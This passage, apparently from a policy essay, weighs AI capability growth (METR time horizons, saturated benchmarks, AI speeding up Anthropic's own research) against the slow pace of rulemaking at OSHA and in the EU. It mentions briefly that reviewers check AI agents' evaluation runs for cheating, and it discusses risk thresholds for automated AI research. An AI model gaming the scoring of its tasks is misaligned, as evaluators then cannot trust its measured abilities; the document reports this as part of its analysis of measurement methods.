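That acceleration is real, but it is in computing power, which is an input, and no single test has measured AI's abilities from 1956 to the present. The early forecasts were also badly wrong. If a government had believed Simon in 1965 and written rules for machines that could do any job, those rules would have had nothing to apply to for decades. This is a good reason to rely on measured results where they exist, which for AI is mostly in the last few years.

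### Measuring AI in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, tries to express their ability in a unit anyone can understand. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has four steps.

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It pays experienced professionals to do them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.
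2. It gives an AI model the tools to work on its own and runs it on the same tasks, six times each. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's chance of success against the logarithm of task length.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If p is the chance of success and t the task length in minutes, the curve is

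ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

where α stands for the model's ability and β for how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. A model with α = 6 and β = 1 has a horizon of 64 minutes. The same curve gives it a 73% chance on a 32-minute task and 27% on a 128-minute task. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which for this model would be about 24 minutes.

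The hours describe how long a task takes a person, though people often misread them as how long an AI can work alone. AI agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than a person. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

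The people METR timed were also new to the code they worked on. Someone who already knows a project would often be quicker, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

### A doubling time that got shorter

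METR published its first time-horizon estimates in March 2025. The best public models then had a horizon of about an hour, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, and re-estimated 14 models. METR calculated the trend with both sets of tasks, so readers can see how much of the change came from the models and how much from the tasks.

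| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old scores for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For models since 2023, changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. But the doubling time also gets shorter down each column, where the tasks stay mostly the same and the period changes. With a doubling time of 196 days, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year, and with 109 days, about tenfold. So the percentage growth rate rose, unlike that of chip density after 1965 or scientific papers over the last two centuries. The estimate for the shortest period is the least certain, since it is based on few models and METR gave no interval for it. For models since 2023, the 95% interval on the new tasks was 107 to 161 days.

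The new tasks also soon became too easy. Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because almost none of the tasks were hard enough to show where the model would fail.

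Using longer and harder tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the doubling time was about 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. A rise from one hour to 27 in the 20 months from March 2025 is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. That is a little slower than their fitted trend but much faster than the original seven months.

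Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards success. Developers could raise spending on this training very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it was a large part. The November estimate, also about tenfold a year, shows no clear sign of that slowdown. Its doubling time is longer than the 89 days for models since 2024, but the two figures come from different tasks.

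### How well the estimate holds up

METR treats the length of each task as known, but in January 2026 it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's working speeds would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the true figure for a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

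An error that affects every task equally does not change the doubling time. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon is too, and the ratio between an old model and a new one is still correct. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler could not test this because METR has not published the necessary data.

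A deeper problem is that equal steps on METR's time scale may not represent equal increases in difficulty. METR assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length for humans doubles. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead estimated this relationship by reanalysing results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

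Their curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did, on all 12 measures they used. The correction matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4 from 2023. Some of the apparent progress between GPT-4 and early 2025 came from crossing the flat stretch, which took less improvement than the chart suggests. The later rise from one hour to more than a day is above that stretch, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

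Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and rescaled the results, they matched METR's almost exactly. The chart therefore probably reflects a real improvement in software work, even if its unit is less reliable than it looks. They also warn that the relationship between length and difficulty may change again for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where there are no data. The relationship can be weak outside software, and METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding.

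Gregory Lewis takes the objection further in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026). Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, because a small step in score may be a huge step in usefulness, or the reverse. In his view, answering questions such as whether AI is accelerating requires a scale where the distance between scores means something, and benchmarks don't provide one. METR tries to supply such a scale by using human hours, but the flat stretch shows that it succeeds only in part. A ranking is still enough for some legal purposes, such as when a regulator needs to know only whether a model has passed a certain level of skill.

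### Tests that ran out within two years

Other tests also show rapid change, and they too are becoming too easy. One is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, whose hardest part is called Tier 4. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer distinguish the best models.

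Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert questions from many academic disciplines. Phan and colleagues (2025) created it and chose the name because they wanted a final test of its kind. The Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, such as design and data work, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The latest scores on both come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

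| Test | Best score at launch | Best score in late 2026 | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8%, January 2025 | 74.2%, November 2026 | 22 months |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 | 13 months |

These pairs are imperfect comparisons because Epoch revised Tier 4 between the two dates, and the model that scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam could use tools. The dates also depend on how hard the designers made the tests. If most questions on a test are about equally hard, a steadily improving model will score near zero for years, then answer most of them correctly within months as its ability reaches that level, after which its score can barely rise. A sudden jump in a score is therefore weak evidence of a sudden jump in ability. The table does show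 that tests specialists designed to be beyond AI stayed beyond it for only a year or two.

The Remote Labor Index is probably the most useful of the three for judging economic effects, because it scores whole projects as a client would. It also separates models that look similar on other measures. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on it, while GPT-6 Astra, which had just exhausted FrontierMath's hardest tier, scored about 21%.

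New tests cost more as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that extending METR's method with two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. METR also needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and cannot cover every release. In mid-2026, its page listed three recent models without estimates, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The people who measure AI therefore also struggle to keep pace with it, as do governments that rely on their figures.

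### Work that a program cannot score

Most of this evidence comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, because the program that scores the test can also provide the reward. Fast improvement on these tasks may therefore be weak evidence of progress in work where success is hard to define or takes years to show.

In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, but all three lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, and it warned that the speed-up might not be general. It found no similar change on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

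METR's November 2026 update added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But on coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR had tested. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on the hard-to-score tasks, so their lag in judgment may not be permanent.

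The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work is far larger than most forecasters assume. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. Naam used the 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times in five. For the same models, the chart-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, the chart implied 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios put OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes and Google's at about 9 minutes.

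METR's earlier work gave reason to expect a gap in this direction. METR had found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. For example, code can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a colleague to use.

The size of the gap is much less certain. Naam estimated the METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, instead of using measured horizons. Any errors in that conversion carry through to his ratios. Naam also notes that employees sometimes set impossible tasks, whereas METR removes broken tasks from its tests. If one request in four has no workable solution, no model can reach 80% success at any task length.

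Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart-based forecasts predicted. This may be the more important result for premise 1, because tests would still measure the speed of progress correctly if the gap between tests and work were constant, but would exaggerate it if the gap were growing. But four months is a short period, and staff may have given harder problems to better models, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved. His figures are good evidence that a company cannot hand a day's work to a model with a 27-hour horizon and trust the result, but weaker evidence that progress is slow.

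### Whether AI now speeds up its own development

An AI company can use its models to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next model. If this helps enough, AI progress speeds up, as MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast. From August to October 2026, METR's staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether this speed-up was already happening. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

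*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were getting better at clearly defined tasks at roughly double the pace of the 19 months before October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that, by METR's comparison, Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

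Outsiders can examine only the part of the case that uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

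Whether outsiders see the acceleration depends partly on which models they count. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once it included recent models that Anthropic uses internally. Someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. A government that looks only at products on sale may therefore miss the fastest progress.

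METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

Most of the evidence behind these conclusions is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen, but readers have to trust its judgment of what that evidence showed. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a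 job at Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The public figures support an acceleration at Anthropic better than they support the factor of two. Nearly all the analyses show an acceleration, but the lowest figure is only 1.1, and many of the benchmarks in the index are close to saturation. Lewis's objection applies here too, since "twice as fast" assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. People inside the company reported the same thing, and although they had a stake in the result, even the measure's critics would have trouble explaining why their reports agreed with it.

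From the assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4% in even their most aggressive forecasting model. They now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to build an AI it would rather have than its entire human research staff, unless someone deliberately slows development.

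Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but he is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. Better models supply more research labour, but researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and its supply has not sped up. A doubling in speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest version of this bottleneck, but a shortage could still limit experiments later, when research labour is plentiful.

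Lawmakers could in principle offset a single doubling in the speed of AI progress by halving the time they take to make a rule, but no fixed improvement in procedure would be enough if progress kept accelerating. METR's evidence supports the one-time doubling fairly well, while continued acceleration is still a forecast.

METR also reviewed the section on automated research in the risk report Anthropic published in August. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even with internal data, the two organisations could not settle in real time whether the models had crossed a threshold set in advance.

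### Capable models and slow organisations

Law often has to deal with how people use a technology, which depends only partly on what the technology can do. AI products have gained users very quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users for the company as a whole. Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to a billion in the year to October 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026).

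OpenAI's user numbers doubled three times in about two years, then grew by half in the next year. At that later rate, they would take about 20 months to double. Percentage growth in users has slowed, as it must once a product has reached a large part of the world's population. Over the same period, the doubling time of METR's horizon has shortened.

A count of weekly users can include people who ask for only one recipe, so it doesn't measure how much people use AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) emphasize this in *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known argument that AI will change society slowly. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the products that companies build on them, and the spread of those products through the economy. They note that by August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5%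 of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they merely replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, arranged the machines in the order of production and retrained their workers, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet the same limits, because people, firms and institutions have to change their habits, and those changes can't be distributed like software. They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, since users there need reliable systems and regulators already demand evidence.

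If they are right, premise 1 is true of AI models but much less true of the effects that most regulation deals with. A health ministry would have years to watch how hospitals use a new model, even if developers replaced that model every few months. Naam's figures fit this view, because an assistant that fails at one in five tasks longer than about ten minutes needs constant checking, and a firm cannot reorganise its work around it.

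The argument has become harder to sustain for AI companies. If METR is right, AI changed the pace of the main work across Anthropic within about a year. AI companies can adopt the technology unusually easily because their staff understand the tools, they can test code by running it, and few outside rules govern how they do research. But they also decide how fast the models improve, so their quick adoption affects everyone else, even if hospitals and factories take decades to adopt AI.

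Slow diffusion also offers no protection against harms that don't require wide adoption. A firm must reorganise before AI makes it much more productive, but a criminal looking for a security flaw needs only access to one capable model and can start the day it is released. Rules for AI in hospitals can therefore change at the pace hospitals adopt it, while safeguards against misuse of the most capable models have to keep up with new releases.

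## Why a binding rule takes years to make

Whether rules can keep up with new AI models depends on how quickly the models appear and on L, the time it takes to make a rule. Premise 2 is that L has not shrunk.

The American rule on silica dust shows how long the process can take. Workers breathe this dust when they cut stone or concrete, and enough of it causes silicosis, a scarring of the lungs. In 1974 the US government's research institute for workplace health recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which makes the binding rules, began work on this one in 1997, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. OSHA published a proposal in 2013, adopted the 50-microgram limit in 2016, and began enforcing it on building sites in September 2017,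 43 years after the recommendation. It had estimated that the rule would save nearly 700 lives a year, as the law professor Thomas McGarity noted in *Justice Denied* (2013), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

Few rules take that long, but most go through the same steps.

### From evidence to enforcement

Someone first has to connect a harm to its cause. Silicosis usually appears ten years or more after a worker starts breathing the dust, and by then the worker may have changed jobs. Governments may also be counting the wrong things. Liu calls this part of the delay "observational lag" and notes that statistics on industrial robots count machines per 10,000 factory workers but don't record which tasks the machines took over. Connecting a harm to its cause can take weeks after an explosion and decades for a slow disease.

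An agency that knows about a hazard still has to choose to regulate it ahead of others. OSHA covers more than eight million workplaces and typically assigns about five people to a new standard. Its heads serve for about three years and tend to bring new priorities, so a rule that takes eight years has to remain a priority through two or three changes of leadership.

Drafting is usually the longest step, mostly because of the evidence a rule needs. The Supreme Court requires OSHA to show that a hazard poses a significant risk and that employers have the technology and money to comply. Other courts require OSHA to show this industry by industry, but its researchers can generally visit only the workplaces whose owners let them in. Getting approval for an industry survey takes at least a year, and consulting small businesses adds about eight months. The White House then reviews the draft, which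 took two and a half years for silica. On average, OSHA took about four and a half years from starting work on a rule to publishing a proposal.

After that, anyone may comment, and OSHA holds hearings where a judge may let opponents cross-examine witnesses. This stage took another 39 months on average.

In the European Union, the European Commission proposes a law, and then the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to negotiate and agree on the same text. They do most of the bargaining in three-way meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues. Between 2019 and 2024, laws agreed at first reading, the earliest stage, took an average of 17 months, and laws that needed a second reading took 39 months, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024). Disagreement between governments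 can take far longer to resolve. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* mentions a directive on women on company boards that the Council had blocked for ten years.

Many laws, including the EU's AI Act, state a goal and leave the details to technical standards. A law may require adequate accuracy, for example, while a standard specifies how to measure it. Committees of experts from companies, national standards bodies and elsewhere write these standards by consensus. A standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, according to the International Organization for Standardization. To have a standard ready when a law takes effect, a committee may have to start before the legislature has settled what the law requires.

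Firms then need time to comply, and regulators need time to hire and train staff. The Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, in January 2012. It passed in 2016 and applied from May 2018, after a two-year transition. The French regulator imposed the first large fine, €50 million on Google, in January 2019, seven years after the proposal. Even then, a regulator with too few inspectors may enforce a rule in only some of the places where the rule applies. OSHA, for example, can inspect only a fraction of American workplaces in a year.

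Opponents can also go to court. In the United States they have 60 days to challenge a new OSHA standard, and if they win, the agency may have to start again. After OSHA lost two court cases over its first standards on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, it took seven years to issue a permanent one.

A treaty needs an extra step because it binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea from 1973 to 1982, and it came into force in 1994, after 60 countries had ratified it. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but 44 named countries must ratify it before it takes effect, and some still hadn't by 2025.

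### What 58 workplace standards show

GAO timed all 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010, from the first public sign of work to the final rule. They took 7 years and 9 months on average. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolds at building sites, took 19 years.

| Decade of final rule | Standards | Start of work to final rule | Proposal to final rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
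| 1980s | 24 | 70 months | 30 months |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 months | 50 months |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 months | 36 months |

GAO saw no clear trend in these figures, but flaws in the count could hide a real trend or create a false one. OSHA opened in 1971, so no standard it finished in the 1980s could have taken 19 years, which holds down the average for that decade. The average for the 2000s leaves out unfinished work, such as the silica rule and a beryllium rule begun in 2000. OSHA also issued fewer than half as many standards in the 2000s as in the 1990s. When an agency finishes fewer rules, more hazards go without one, even if each finished rule takes no longer than before.

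The officials and outside experts GAO interviewed mostly blamed the delays on added procedures, changing priorities and strict court review. GAO did not measure how much each contributed. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* quotes a GAO official who said that in some cases they couldn't tell why OSHA took so long.

The nine standards for which Congress or a court set a time frame took 55 months on average, about half as long as the others. The deadlines may not explain the whole difference, since Congress also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures for at least three of the nine.

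### The dispute over ossification

American agencies make most of their important rules by notice and comment, a procedure that dates from 1946. The agency publishes a proposal, invites comments, and issues the final rule with the "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose that the statute requires. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, described the ossification that Marchant pointed to. He argued that extra procedures, analyses and outside reviews had made the process so burdensome that agencies were looking for ways around it.

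Courts began to require that an agency's "concise" statement explaining a rule include a reasoned answer to every significant comment. As a result, a well-funded opponent can now hire consultants to attack each detail of a proposal, and the agency has to answer every significant objection because one gap could lead a court to send the whole rule back. Presidents also required cost-benefit analyses, and Congress required studies of the effects on small businesses.

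In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), the political scientist Susan Yackee and the law professor Jason Yackee tested the thesis on rules from the Department of the Interior, which manages federal land and wildlife. They measured the days between each proposal and its final rule from 1950 to 1990, and compared proposals made before 1976 with later ones.

| | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
| --- | --- | --- |
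| Final within about 200 days | 80% | 40% |
| Final within a year | 90% | 65% |
| Time for 90% to become final | About 1 year | About 2 years |
| Proposals that became rules at all | 89% | 88% |

They concluded that the evidence for serious ossification was fairly weak, because most rules still took less than a year and agencies rarely gave up on a proposal. That conclusion depends on their benchmark for ossification, which was that most rules took more than two years. They derived that figure from McGarity's own examples. Their data still show that the process slowed down.

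An earlier study, Yackee and Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It reported that the results "largely disconfirm" the thesis that procedural constraints slow rulemaking, and that these constraints might even speed rules up at first. But this period began after the slowdown in the Interior data, so the study can't show whether procedures added in the 1970s caused that slowdown. There is also some evidence that White House review isn't to blame. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a study of 150 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules that found almost no link between such review and how long a rule took.

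In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, the law professor Richard Pierce (2012) objected that the Yackees had counted only the time after a rule was proposed. A study of 90 EPA rulemakings on toxic air pollution found that the agency spent four years on a rule before proposing it and a year and a half afterwards, so counting from the proposal would miss almost three-quarters of the time. Pierce applied the same ratio to the Interior rules and suggested that most had taken six to eight years. That estimate is doubtful, because a routine rule about a national park needs much less preparation than one on toxic emissions.

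He was more convincing about which rules to count. Only about a hundred rules a year have large economic effects, so any average mostly reflects the thousands of routine ones. McGarity agreed in 2013 that the process works reasonably well for minor rules and limited his claim to high-stakes ones. The Interior data fit that distinction. Between 1974 and 1990, the department's wildlife agency finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year of proposing them, but fewer than 60% of its endangered species rules, which are often controversial.

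The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* criticizes the thesis for relying on anecdotes, such as a worker-safety rule that spent three years in White House review. The criticism is partly fair, since Pierce admits that nobody has systematically timed a large number of high-stakes rules from start to finish. The OSHA figures come closest, and they support his claim that the process is long but not his claim that it keeps getting slower.

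### Why disasters speed things up

On 20 November 1968, an explosion at a coal mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. Thirteen months later Congress passed a new coal mine safety act, and Yackee and Yackee cite the disaster as one reason. The explosion made legislators all pay attention to the danger of mines at the same time, though they learned little new from it, since mines had been exploding for generations.

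The political scientist John Kingdon explained this in 1984 with the idea of a policy window. The many known problems, the many proposed solutions and the few subjects that politicians want to act on mostly develop separately, but a disaster can bring them together for a short time. Opponents of a rule can normally win by keeping it off the agenda, but after a disaster they have to defend doing nothing in front of the victims' families.

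A disaster mainly shortens the time it takes to get a problem onto lawmakers' agenda. It speeds up drafting less, unless somebody already has a proposal ready. The 1969 act also limited coal dust, which causes black lung disease. The disease killed many more miners than explosions did, but never dozens at once. Lawmakers may not take up a slow harm like silicosis on its own for decades.

A disaster can also speed up a treaty. The Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to warn others of nuclear accidents. It came into force in October, six months after the explosion, whereas the Law of the Sea took 21 years. But the convention was modest, and few governments had reason to oppose it.

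### Laws made in days or weeks

In March 2020 the British Parliament took six days to pass the Coronavirus Act, which gave the government wide powers to deal with the pandemic. It helped that officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. That November, the European Commission proposed putting more money into the European Investment Fund, and the law was signed just over five weeks later. The European Parliament and the Council took three months to create the EU's digital COVID certificate, and in 2023 they took less than three months to pass an act to speed up ammunition production for Ukraine.

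So people can read and vote on a law in less than the usual 17 months. Human reaction times, in von Neumann's terms, may set some limit, but ordinary lawmaking is much slower than that limit requires. The European Parliament used its urgent procedure for 61 files between 2019 and 2024, after many years in which the procedure had played no role. Most of these files were narrow or temporary measures with broad support. For example, the investment fund law passed by 652 votes to 30. A general law on a disputed technology would lack both the limited scope and the broad support.

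Politics also affects how long ordinary rules take. *A Race for the Regs* found that between 1997 and 2014, American agencies finished rules faster when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, and faster still when the law set a deadline.

Passing laws quickly has drawbacks even when it works. Members of the European Parliament worried that urgent votes bypassed the committees that normally examine a law. In 2024 they changed the procedure to require a detailed justification and, in most cases, a committee report. They objected more strongly to Article 122 of the EU treaty, which lets the Council act in an emergency without Parliament. The Commission made 14 proposals under this article from 2020 to 2023.

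Hurrying one rule can also delay others. In the late 1990s OSHA rushed to finish an ergonomics standard, meant to prevent injuries from repetitive or awkward work. The agency assigned nearly 50 full-time staff from its standards office and half of its economists to the job, and several other standards had to wait. A government can rush some rules this way, but it would need many more people to rush all of them.

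Emergency powers may be hard to use as well. OSHA can issue a temporary standard at once if workers face "grave danger". It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down all or part of five. In 1983 OSHA estimated that six months of tighter asbestos limits would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but a court found the estimate too uncertain. OSHA did not use the power again until the Covid-19 pandemic. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked its most ambitious attempt, a requirement that large employers have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested. By contrast, the mine safety agency issued five emergency standards between 1987 and 2012, and nobody had challenged any of them in court by then. It oversees a single industry that its inspectors know well, and courts apply a more lenient test to its rules.

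### The case for slow procedure

The fastest of the 58 standards that GAO examined was one of only two that failed completely. In 1989, after 15 months of work, OSHA set new or updated limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once. A court struck them all down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk at existing levels or that each new limit was feasible. The other was the ergonomics standard. OSHA finished it within a year of proposing it, and Congress then cancelled it.

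These two cases show how extra time can be worthwhile. Hearings can expose a mistake while it is still easy to correct, and a rule with solid evidence behind it is harder for a court or a new government to overturn. But two cases don't prove that haste causes failure, and OSHA took only six months to turn its proposal on lead in construction into a final rule that survived. Jordan (2000) argues that court review delays agencies less than critics say and can improve rules by making agencies give reasons. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research group that favours free markets, defends even more formal procedures for some rules, arguing that getting them right could easily be worth the delay.

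McGarity's side can also cite the air-contaminant case. Requiring separate proof for hundreds of chemicals discouraged OSHA from combining rules again, and workers went back to the old limits. OSHA made many of its older rules quickly, in its first two years, when it could adopt existing industry standards without public comment. The vast majority of those standards have never changed. Slow procedure therefore also delays the correction of bad or outdated rules, which its defenders tend to overlook.

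Pierce gives an example of good regulation with hardly any procedure. In 1852 Congress created a board to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. The board had to give reasons for its actions, but no court could review them, and within five years explosions had fallen by 80%. The American car safety agency, by contrast, once took almost twenty years to issue a rule on a single well-known hazard. The comparison makes the steamboat board look better than it should, because boiler explosions are obvious and their causes are fairly easy to find. A board with the same freedom could do much more harm if it guessed wrong about a chemical whose effects take twenty years to appear.

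The writer Stewart Brand made a broader case for slowness in his 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*. He divides a civilisation into six layers, from fastest to slowest: fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. The fast layers try new things, and the slow ones preserve what works and keep the other layers stable. On this view, a legislature that rewrote its laws with every new product would be failing at its job, because people could no longer plan around the law.

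Brand's "pace layers" are a good argument against making law move as fast as technology. But the idea doesn't establish how slow governance should be, or that eight years is better than four. Brand also warns that fast layers can push slow ones beyond what they can bear, as when commerce uses up natural resources faster than they recover. The argument for patience is strongest when mistakes in the fast layer are small and reversible, and much weaker for a technology that could do permanent damage before the slower layers react.

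### Whether lawmaking has slowed down

EU lawmaking kept about the same pace between 2014 and 2024, although Marchant thought that legal institutions might be getting slower. Laws adopted at first reading took 18 months on average between 2014 and 2019 and 17 months between 2019 and 2024, while those adopted at second reading took 39 months in both periods. Weighting these figures by the share of laws adopted at each reading, as given in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025), gives an average of about 20 months for each period. Emergency laws lowered the later average. From 2019 to 2021, EU laws took 19 months overall, but 24 months when the urgent ones are excluded.

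The U.S. Interior Department clearly became slower at making rules after 1975. Since about 1980, neither the OSHA figures nor the Yackees' wider study shows a further slowdown, although OSHA finishes fewer standards than it used to. There is the least evidence on the most contested rules, which would probably include new rules on AI.

Premise 2 is therefore well supported, since there is no sign that ordinary lawmaking has become much faster. The stronger claim, that institutions keep getting slower, is well supported only for American agencies in the 1970s. If L has stayed roughly constant since then, any widening of the gap over the past four decades must have come mainly from r, the pace of technological change.

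## What a delay costs when the technology keeps doubling

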